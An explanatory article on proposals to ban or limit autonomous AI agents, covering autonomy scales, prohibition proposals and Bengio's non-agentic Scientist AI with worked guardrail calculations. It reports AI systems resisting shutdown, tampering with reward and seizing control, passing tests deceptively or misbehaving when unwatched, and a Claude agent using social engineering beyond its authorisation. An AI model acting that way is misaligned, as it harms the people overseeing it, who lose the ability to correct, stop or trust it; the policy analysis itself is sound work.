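# Restricting AI systems from acting autonomously in the world: the proposals, their economic cost and their enforceability

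## What it means for an AI system to act autonomously

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves those actions to its user. Companies began selling agents widely in the mid-2020s, first for writing software, and researchers and lawmakers now disagree about how much agents should do without a person deciding. Some want to forbid or limit such autonomy. Others hold that most of the economic value of AI depends on it, or that nobody could enforce a rule against it.

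### Booking a trip

Suppose a traveller needs a flight from Chicago to Lisbon for under $900. The simplest system compares fares and suggests the best few, and the traveller picks one and pays on the airline's site. If the ranking is poor, the traveller can ignore it.

A system that asks for approval and then pays goes further. In November 2026 the travel-technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms announced that they had completed such a purchase with a real airline, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). An agent fetched live offers, the user checked the flight and approved that booking at that price, the agent paid, and the airline's system issued the ticket. The agent never received the card number. Mastercard's software compared the payment with what the user had approved and would have blocked it if the two didn't match.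 Any further purchase needed a new approval. This was a demonstration, and the companies gave no date for a public service.

A fully autonomous system completes the whole task alone. A traveller gives it dates and a budget, and hears about the flight after the system has bought the ticket. Mastercard has planned for that as well. The marketing-news site PPC Land describes a mode in which the agent buys within limits that the customer set beforehand, and merchants decide whether to ask for another confirmation. Mastercard anticipates disputes, such as when an agent books a flight over budget. Some customers seem willing to give an AI this freedom. Case (2026), in *Travellers hand wallets to AI*, reports a survey across 11 countries in which one traveller in three said they would let an AI spend $1,000 without approval, though they might not do so in practice. Sellers can be warier. In November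 2026, United Airlines barred AI agents from booking for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported. The airline's terms still allow agents that have its written permission, according to Southern (2026), in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*.

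The same AI model could be used in all three systems. They differ in whether the model's output appears on a screen or triggers a card payment, and in whether a person has to approve the action first.

### Agent, autonomy, affordances

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent note in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s, and they cite two current company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. To count agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic instead defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, because this was easier to observe.

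The difference would matter to a legislator. A chatbot that runs one web search before answering has a tool, so it passes the counting test, yet few people would say it accomplishes tasks independently. The proposals to restrict agents mostly concern systems that take many actions in sequence toward a goal.

Two properties of such systems need separate names. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Affordances are the actions it is able to take at all. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, and which runs in the background all day with nobody watching, has a lot of autonomy and hardly any affordances. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a credit card that asks before every click is the reverse. The calculator comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute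 at Columbia University. (They write "agency" for the capacity to act that a system's tools give it, which is close to what others call affordances.)

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank what an AI system can do on five levels. The first is a model that only works on text a person gives it. The second covers safe local tools, and the third covers read-only access to outside sources. The fourth covers changes that are easy to reverse, such as creating a draft record, and the fifth covers commitments such as payments and official filings. Holding a fare for a day belongs on the fourth level, and buying a non-refundable ticket belongs on the fifth. Safin and Balta add that whether an action is reversible does not depend on who authorised it. A traveller who approves the wrong non-refundable ticket still cannot get a refund. They also doubt that designers can,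 in practice, set a system's autonomy independently of the range of actions available to it. The more autonomy a system has, the fewer chances a person gets to catch its errors, so the narrower that range should be.

### Three components of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency differently, as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors are concerned about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

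Bengio and colleagues illustrate a lack of affordances with locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind intact. A person with the condition may be very intelligent but, as they put it, cannot act on the world. But many patients can spell out messages by moving their eyes, and even this narrow channel to other people is an affordance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system on an isolated computer can likewise affect the world through the people who read its output, and that internet access widens its reach enormously.

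Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to estimate the probability of each label has no preference in this sense, but it acquires one if its designers give one label twice the weight of another. A language model trained only to predict human text also has no goals, but companies then train it to follow instructions and earn good ratings, which typically gives it some. Finally, intelligence covers acquiring knowledge, reasoning with it and using it.

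Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A developer can limit a system's affordances by giving it read-only access, or its intelligence by training it on one narrow job, such as driving. Bengio and colleagues prefer to remove goal-directedness, with a design they call Scientist AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

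The claim is weaker than it sounds, because all three components come in degrees and no existing instrument can confirm that a system has no goals. Scientist AI seems to allow for this, since it also limits affordances for redundancy. Human approval fits into this scheme as a limit on affordances rather than as a separate component. In the Mastercard test, for example, the agent could spend only what a person had just confirmed.

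### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, each defined by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The table applies the scale to the trip instead.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, while the user plans and decides | The user searches for flights; the agent summarises the fare rules |
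| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time | The agent compares flights while the user chooses a hotel |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and advice | The agent drafts the itinerary and asks whether price or arrival time matters more |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, stopping when it gets stuck or needs a signature | The agent settles everything and asks for a yes before paying |
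| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout; the user can read the logs and press an off-switch | The ticket arrives by email |

Scales like this have a long history, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts before adopting the five levels. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues add the argument that the level is the developer's choice. In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same from level 1 to level 5, and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its developer builds it that way.

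The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. A level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are serious enough to ask about, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists as an open problem, along with users who approve requests without reading them. The definition of level 5 also varies. In the original scale, the user can only switch the agent off, while Safin and Balta, who borrow the scale, let the user intervene. A statute that prohibited "level 5 systems" would have to specify which definition it used.

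Users also change how much autonomy an agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, requires a person to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. Across agents that other companies build on Claude, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those two figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often can't see what its customers' systems do next.

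### Closed environments and open deployment

How much a given level of autonomy matters depends on the setting. A closed environment, such as a game, a simulator or an isolated computer, is intended to keep the system's actions from having any effect outside it. In open deployment, a system's actions affect real people, accounts, machines or markets.

A program that plays the board game Go can have a lot of agency within a closed environment. It plays to win, nobody approves its moves, and the best such programs play better than any human. But the rules of its world fit on one page of code, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and it can only place stones, so the worst result is a lost game.

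A trading program may have a simple goal and only a few possible moves, such as buy, sell and wait, but each order it places on an exchange spends somebody's money and can shift the price other people pay. The program is in a closed environment while it practises on recorded prices, and its owner can put it into open deployment by connecting it to an exchange. An outsider may not be able to tell whether it has been connected. Anthropic found customers' agents placing cryptocurrency trades on their own, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but could not determine whether the trades were real.

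The Knight Institute essay accepts that a closed environment may justify even a level 5 agent if its developers are careful. Open deployment is harder to justify because training can leave a system with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. When such a system only gives answers, a person can notice bad advice and ignore it, but a system that can act can make payments, send messages or run code before anyone has checked. A capable enough agent might also act to keep people from correcting it.

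### From "tool AI" to commercial agents

The proposal that AI should answer questions rather than act predates the systems it now concerns. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worried about superhuman AI and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected such an AI to be an agent that maximises some measure of value, so it wanted to work out a safe measure in advance. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory behind that measure. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, which he called "tool" AI.

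Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The software has no goal that misleading the driver would serve. In his account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action with the reasoning and likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. He argued that programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so they could build a very intelligent system without writing the instruction to carry out the action.

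Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. Gathering data is itself an action, but he argued that a tool that needed more data could recommend what to collect and leave the collecting to people. If someone built an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, he thought a better theory of safe goals would hardly help, because a person in that much of a hurry would probably ignore it. He thought the world would then need security measures to stop the launch. His critics' reply that tools tend to turn into agents is still disputed.

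A small amount of code can turn a system that answers questions into an agent. In 2023 the open-source program Auto-GPT did this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model that by itself only produces text. GPT-4 wrote down a next step toward the user's goal, and Auto-GPT carried it out, for instance by searching the web or saving a file, then gave the result back to the model as input for the following step. Users confirmed each step unless they turned on a "continuous mode". Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating steps without making progress.

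By 2026 agents were ordinary products, at least for programmers. Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who used Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's early-2026 data, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

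People have taken four positions on what to do about such systems. The strictest is that governments should prohibit powerful autonomous systems, because people might be unable to stop a capable agent with the wrong goals. Bengio and others would rather develop systems that explain and predict, and let people do the acting. Supporters of graded limits would give agents more autonomy where the stakes are low and mistakes are easy to undo, and require human approval elsewhere. Opponents of restrictions argue that they would forfeit much of AI's value, or would fail because nobody could enforce them.

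## The case for prohibiting powerful autonomous systems

Supporters of a prohibition think some AI systems are too dangerous to build, at least until someone can show that people would stay in control of them. They disagree about which systems those are. Depending on the proposal, the prohibition would cover giving a capable model autonomy, building an agent that plans far ahead, using too much computing power, or letting an agent write and run its own code.

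### Four proposals

The earliest of the four comes from two blog posts Bengio wrote in 2023. In *AI Scientists*, he suggested banning powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world "unless proven safe". In a later post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he wrote that a ban on powerful systems with autonomy and agency, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", would be a good start.

In 2024 the computer scientist Michael Cohen, with Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, argued in *Science* that governments should stop developers from building capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, summarised the proposal in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024).

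*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for a cap on computing power and a licensing system for the most capable autonomous systems. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against agents that can write and run their own code. The paper came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

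| Proposal | Forbidden systems | Threshold | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | Powerful systems with autonomy and agency | Abilities beyond those of GPT-4 | Proof that the system is safe |
| Cohen and co-authors, 2024 | Long-term planning agents | Enough training resources that the agent might be able to escape human control | A way to verify that such an agent would not escape |
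| Aguirre, 2025 | Any model above a computing cap; below the cap, autonomous, general and expert-level systems without official approval | Cap of 10²⁷ operations in total, or 10²⁰ per second in use | For the cap, an international agreement; for approval, a guarantee that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 2025 | Fully autonomous agents | Writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints" | No condition given |

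GPT-4 was the strongest public model when Bengio wrote. Ordinary commercial agents in 2026 run on much stronger models, so the same wording would now cover nearly all of them. He seems to have meant GPT-4 as an illustration, because he soon dropped it. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe" (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). He also wanted strict requirements or bans for advanced systems whose training can produce goals that nobody specified, until there is clear evidence that they are safe. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

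Cohen and his co-authors define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that they never specify how much computing power is enough to make such an agent dangerous. In a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Cohen said officials would set the threshold by listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating what computing power and kind of training could produce them. He did not settle on a figure. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however well they do it, and he accepted that the ban would stop some harmless agents too.

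Aguirre would base an outright ban on computing power and regulate autonomy through permits. He rates each system on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out multi-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it was not trained for. Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and GPT-4 only in generality.

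Developers could freely train a system with one strong property. They would have to register a system with two, and could release it only after independent audits and official approval of a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low. For a system with all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and release would require a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm and an off-switch that nobody can remove. Many agents on sale in 2026 would probably need the authority's approval, since they carry out long tasks in many fields and match experts in some of them. Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would also make developers of such systems strictly liable for any harm, starting immediately.

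### From goals to avoiding shutdown

Bengio, Cohen and Aguirre fear that a system with an ordinary goal could resist the people in charge of it. Their argument starts with how current models come to pursue goals through training, which Bengio described in September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Companies first train a model to imitate human writing. Because people write in pursuit of goals, the model picks up patterns that carry those goals. The companies then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, its use of software tools and its ability to win human approval. After training, the model behaves as if it were still being rewarded. Bengio adds that saying the model "seeks" something is shorthand, like saying a plant seeks sunlight, and doesn't imply consciousness.

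Any large goal requires intermediate steps, or subgoals. Bengio's *AI Scientists* gives the example of an agent trying to cure cancer, which might adopt the subgoal of disrupting a molecular pathway that cancer cells use to evade the immune system. That subgoal is welcome, but the developer did not choose it and may not foresee the next one. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes a case in which people ask an AI to fix climate change without making clear what they would count as harm, and it designs a virus that kills a large part of humanity.

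Some subgoals, which researchers call instrumental goals, are useful for almost any goal. A system cannot finish its task after someone has switched it off, so avoiding shutdown helps whether the task is curing cancer or booking flights. Learning about the world and gaining control over it also help. A system can therefore act as if it had a survival instinct even if nobody programmed one, and a person trying to switch it off would then be an obstacle to its task.

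That matters only if the system can do something about it. Bengio and colleagues expect that any AI plan to take control of humanity would be complex and take a long time, so they consider systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors chose which systems to target for much the same reason.

Cohen has also worked out a more formal version of this argument for agents that maximise reward, which he explained to the Center for AI Policy. He assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information whenever doing so is worth the effort. He also assumes that the agent does not rule out that tampering with the source of its reward would benefit it, and that trying this does not take much effort. Cohen concludes that if a takeover is possible, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably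 attempt one, set its own reward to the maximum and then guard the arrangement. Because the chance of interference never falls to zero, the agent could always gain a little by spending more energy on protection. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

He does not claim that this applies to every agent. He says some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent" if anyone knew how to build them. He has also designed an agent that avoids the problem. It works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward from its current session, which ends before anyone can open the door, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the world outside. But an agent in a sealed room cannot deal quickly with the rest of the economy, which is what most businesses want agents for.

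It is less clear how well the argument fits existing models. In 2024 Cohen called the models of the time weak reinforcement learners that owed their strength to imitating human text. Bengio's 2026 account gives reinforcement learning a much larger role, so the argument probably fits today's agents better. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention, because whether resources and continued operation are useful to it depends on its objective and the constraints around it.

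Bengio anticipated this objection in 2023 and conceded that harm might not follow. But he argued that nobody has worked out how to align such systems well enough, and that a slight misalignment does more damage the further the AI surpasses human abilities. His argument is a reason to expect some capable agents to resist control, but it does not establish how likely that is.

### The trouble with testing a capable planner

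Governments normally test dangerous products before approving them, and they would not need to prohibit agents if they could test them in the same way. Cohen and his co-authors think such tests stop working once an agent is capable enough, for a reason that is also central to CHAI's summary. An inspector could check whether an agent would escape human control by giving it a chance to do so. If the chance is real, the agent may take it. If the chance is fake and the agent recognises this, it has a strong reason to behave well, because its developer will release it only if it passes. A dangerous agent could therefore produce the same test result as a safe one.

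The inspector could try to disguise the test better. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that he expects this to work for a while, until an agent sees through it. Researchers could spend years publishing hundreds of papers showing that their disguise fools the most advanced agents of the day, but they could not use those results to predict how an agent that saw through the disguise would behave.

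Osogami adds that an agent could behave well until a fixed date, when it would already be in use, or misbehave only when its supervisors were not paying attention. Bengio is concerned that what he calls spot checks can cover only a limited number of questions and require somebody to judge whether each answer could lead to harm.

A failed test is still informative, even when a pass is not, because an agent that tries to escape from a fake environment has shown that it is dangerous. The dilemma also concerns only agents that can recognise a test and could escape from a real environment. A regulator still needs some way to identify those agents. One advantage of using computing power for this is that an agent cannot disguise how much of it the developer used in training.

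Osogami argues that a limit on training would miss the computation an agent performs while running, which gives it much of its reasoning ability. Aguirre's cap on operations per second partly addresses this. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take on its own.

### A comparison of fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues argue that more risks arise as people hand over more control to an agent. They support this by examining 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, one at a time. Their argument hardly relies on subgoals or superhuman planning.

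They rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines. In a simple processor, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when the model summarises the rules of a fare. A router chooses between paths developers defined, such as making a new booking or starting a refund. A tool-calling system chooses a function and its inputs, for instance a fare search with particular dates. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but can use only the functions people gave it. A fully autonomous agent, at the highest level, writes new code and runs it.

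This scale can rank systems differently from the one by Feng and colleagues, which depends on the user's role. A coding agent that asks permission before running each script it has written would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. Mitchell and colleagues would seem to place it at the top of theirs, because it writes and runs new code. An agent that buys non-refundable tickets all day through a payment function written by its developers would rank one step lower on that scale. The words "beyond predefined constraints" might exempt coding agents on isolated computers, but Mitchell and colleagues do not explain how tight the constraints would have to be.

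For the comparison, they collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under the 14 values, then considered how increasing autonomy affects each value. They concluded that autonomy adds to the risk for nine of them, including privacy, safety, security and truthfulness. For the other five, which include efficiency and usefulness to the user, they thought it could add to both the risks and the benefits.

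Security is one of the clearer cases that Mitchell and colleagues make. Developers who control the code an agent can use can, for example, block it from contacting third parties, but an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had already rushed to their stations when people compared the different warning systems and found the error.

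This qualitative review does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm or how serious that harm is. Part of its conclusion also follows from how the scale is defined. If people control less at each higher level, the risk of losing control is bound to rise. The review reports "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, even though it also says that agents become more useful with every level.

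The comparison better supports a smaller point, that the risks are of several kinds and grow together. Hackers could still take over a perfectly accurate agent, for example. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer agents with partial autonomy, and they also want people to keep some control over any AI with general human-level ability.

### Incidents in 2026 and Bengio's response

By 2026 supporters of a prohibition could point to misbehaviour outside the laboratory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the observatory had recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in total. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*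 (2026) describes the July incidents as cases in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully.

That is a broad category, and many of the cases may be minor. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory relies on people who notice an incident and post about it on X. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, and the observatory believes it misses many incidents. But the use of coding agents has also grown quickly, which means there are more agents that could misbehave and more people watching them, so a doubling of reports in one month does not mean that the average agent became twice as unreliable.

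The counts are better evidence that such behaviour happens in everyday use. Tommy Shaffer-Shane of the centre said people sometimes doubt this. The observatory itself makes the modest request that companies monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes three more serious incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) during a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. The think tank rated all three incidents Level 2 on its scale for loss-of-control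 risk. Nobody permanently lost control of the models, but the Claude case supports part of Cohen's warning, because the test itself led to behaviour that nobody had approved.

In his blog post of 11 September, Bengio discussed that summer's incidents, including a July breach involving Hugging Face. He presented his explanations as hypotheses. Training on human approval could account for flattery, for example, because people often rate a pleasing answer above a true one. Agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate and work together. Bengio expects that such behaviour could become more severe as AI becomes more capable, unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

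Twelve days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Developers would have to convince outside experts that each step was safe before training a system and again before releasing it. He also called for licences, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, along with compulsory liability insurance and the reporting of all security incidents.

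Bengio's proposal to the Council covers more systems than his 2023 posts did and uses a more familiar policy tool, licensing. It no longer singles out autonomy, so a system that only answers questions would also need a licence if it could help someone cause a disaster. The developer still bears the burden of proof, which now explicitly applies before training starts. Bengio did not tell the Council what evidence should satisfy the experts.

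### Misuse without autonomy

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. A chatbot that helped someone design a biological weapon would not need to take any action itself. If disasters of that kind are more likely than ones caused by autonomous agents, a ban on autonomous agents restricts the wrong thing.

Bengio replied to this in his Senate testimony by treating deliberate misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. To counter misuse, he proposed licences for people with access to highly capable systems, limits on who can obtain the trained models, partly automated screening of requests, and closer supervision of biotechnology companies. His proposed ban on systems that are not convincingly safe was meant to address misalignment. Aguirre, similarly, would consider placing an expert virology system in a higher risk tier even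 if it had a narrow purpose and never acted on its own.

Autonomy can also make misuse worse. In one of Bengio's scenarios, an AI system orders DNA over the internet and hires people to assemble a deadly pathogen, and those people may not realise what they are making. Someone who wanted to kill people but had no laboratory skills or accomplices could do far more damage with such an agent than with a chatbot. A prohibition would therefore reduce some of the danger from misuse, provided that malicious people could not get hold of an agent anyway. Bengio admitted in 2023 that guidelines for building safe AI would not stop ill-intentioned people from building unsafe systems. This is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but a weaker reason to reject one, because it does not affect the argument about loss of control.

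### What would count as proof

Perhaps no powerful system could ever be "proven safe", as supporters of the prohibition themselves imply. Bengio told the Senate that no current advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that researchers did not even have a roadmap for building capable long-term planners that would decline an opportunity to escape. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligent AI to a fern in charge of General Motors, and thinks that the impossibility of controlling one "approaches a mathematical fact". If they are right, no powerful system would qualify for the ban's exception for safe systems.

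Bengio and Aguirre answer that they would accept less than certainty. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed estimating the probability that an action would cause major harm, and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a tiny threshold chosen by people. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability together with a reason to believe it. Engineers in other dangerous industries already work this way when they publish the average time between failures.

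Aguirre is also hopeful about formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 he thought this was feasible for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend it to much more complex ones.

These answers clarify the standard but do not show that anyone could meet it. Neither Bengio nor Aguirre says how much risk would be acceptable. Aircraft engineers can calculate failure rates because they have long records of tests and flights, but if Cohen is right about testing, nobody could safely collect such records for a capable planner. A mathematical proof does not need these records, but it covers only what someone has defined precisely. It might be possible to define "a person can shut this program down", but proving "this program will not harm people" would require a definition of harm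 and a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of the program's actions.

Supporters can also accept the objection and conclude that the ban should stay in place. In his testimony, Bengio quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a plane would not be allowed to take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. The comparison is persuasive if the danger is nearly as great as Bengio believes. People who think the danger is remote will care more about the harmless and useful agents that Cohen concedes the ban would also stop. Bengio would prefer not to need the proof. He argues that people can have the benefits of AI without first solving the alignment problem if a system can provide them without acting autonomously in the world.

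## The case for systems that explain and predict instead of acting

Much of what people hope to get from AI is knowledge, such as how a disease develops or which drug might treat it. A person can use that knowledge without the AI sending a message or spending money. Bengio bases his alternative to agents on this observation. He thinks developers could make a system as intelligent as they like, provided it has no preference about what happens in the world.

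### Theories and answers

The design is modeled on a scientist who reads everything but never runs an experiment. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio divides the work between two neural networks. One generates theories that could explain the available data, including the results of experiments people have run, and the other answers questions.

More than one theory fits almost any set of observations, so the first network should not settle on a favourite. Instead, it should generate each theory about as often as P(theory | data) warrants. This is the probability that the theory is true given the data, and Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how to calculate it:

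P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(theory) is how plausible the theory was before anyone looked at the data, and it is higher for simpler theories. P(data | theory) is how probable the observations would be if the theory were true. If two theories are equally simple, and the first makes the observations ten times as probable as the second does, the first theory ends up ten times as probable as the second.

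The second network learns only from the first. It answers a question by averaging over the theories and giving the more probable ones more weight:

P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio worries that a model trained by current methods may in effect rely on only one of the theories that fit its data. Such a model could be confident and wrong where the other theories predict something different. Averaging the predictions of all these theories makes the answer reflect their differences.

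Neither network gets a reward for what happens after it answers, not even a good rating from a user. Both would learn only to account for the data. They could still describe people who lie or want power, but Bengio thinks predicting how such people behave does not require sharing their goals.

### Three uses

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes three uses for Scientist AI, one of which is to help human scientists, especially in fields such as healthcare, by suggesting hypotheses and experiments. Bengio and colleagues think predictions are enough to choose an experiment, though the choice may sound like planning. An experiment would help to tell two theories apart if they predict different results, and the system can calculate how much those predictions differ. People would then decide whether to run the experiment.

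Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail on agents that other developers build. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is low enough. This use is meant for a world in which companies build agents anyway. Because the combined system acts in the world, it keeps more of the economic value and the danger of agents than a system that only advises people.

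Finally, researchers could use Scientist AI to help design superintelligent systems more safely. An agent with hidden goals might sabotage or steer that work, but a system without goals would have no reason to. This is the most speculative use, because Scientist AI would have to be very good at AI research before it could help much.

### A guardrail calculation

*AI Safety* (2026), a paper on checks for whole AI systems, mentions an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a power company's computers, and the guardrail applies Bengio's proposed small limit on risk to the chance of a blackout. The numbers below are invented.

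| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a blackout if the theory is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as intended | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| The patch has a minor fault | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| The patch has a serious hidden flaw | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00309 |

The average risk is 0.00309, so if the limit is 0.001, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied on the most likely theory alone would put the risk at zero and install the patch. The guardrail has to keep track of unlikely theories because nearly all of the estimated risk comes from a theory with a 1% chance of being true.

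Averaging can still understate the danger if the unlikely theory is the true one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee on which one member is right, but nobody knows who, and that member can be outvoted. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk estimate given by any theory that is still plausible. For the patch, that estimate is 0.3.

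It is hard to decide which theories count as plausible. If the cautious guardrail ignored theories with a probability below 0.05, it would drop the hidden flaw and put the risk at 0.001. This is within the limit, so it would allow a patch that simple averaging blocks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved that the pessimistic estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true risk, provided that the guardrail considers enough theories and initially gave the true one some probability.

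One experiment tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. An agent had up to 25 turns to learn which levers paid best. A payout above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, the guardrail that averaged across theories prevented every explosion when its limit was low, but allowed many when the limit was higher. The pessimistic guardrail blocked almost everything when it used many theories, which left the agent with little reward, and hardly anything when it used few.

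Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the machine explode when the limit on each action's risk was 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes 25 independent actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has a 93% chance of at least one disaster. At the stricter limit of 0.001, an agent that took 1,000 independent actions, each at the limit, would still have a 63% chance. An agent that takes many actions would need a far lower limit on each one, or a separate limit on its total risk.

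A fixed limit also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. If the old software had a 0.01 chance of causing a blackout, the patch would cut the risk by more than two-thirds, and the guardrail would still block it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead compare the odds of harm if the system releases its output with the odds if it withholds it. That comparison would let the patch through. They caution that their rule assumes withholding is the safe choice, and that other cases need separate analysis.

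### Keeping human goals out of the training

The 2026 paper proposes changing the training data to keep the system from picking up human goals from human text. Software would label each record as either a fact or a claim. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is a claim, stored with its source and date. For example, the system would read "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" as something the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025.

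The system then has to explain why somebody made the claim. It must always consider that the claim may be true, and it may also consider that the author was mistaken or lying. A user can later ask how likely the claim is to be true, which is different from asking what a person would say about it.

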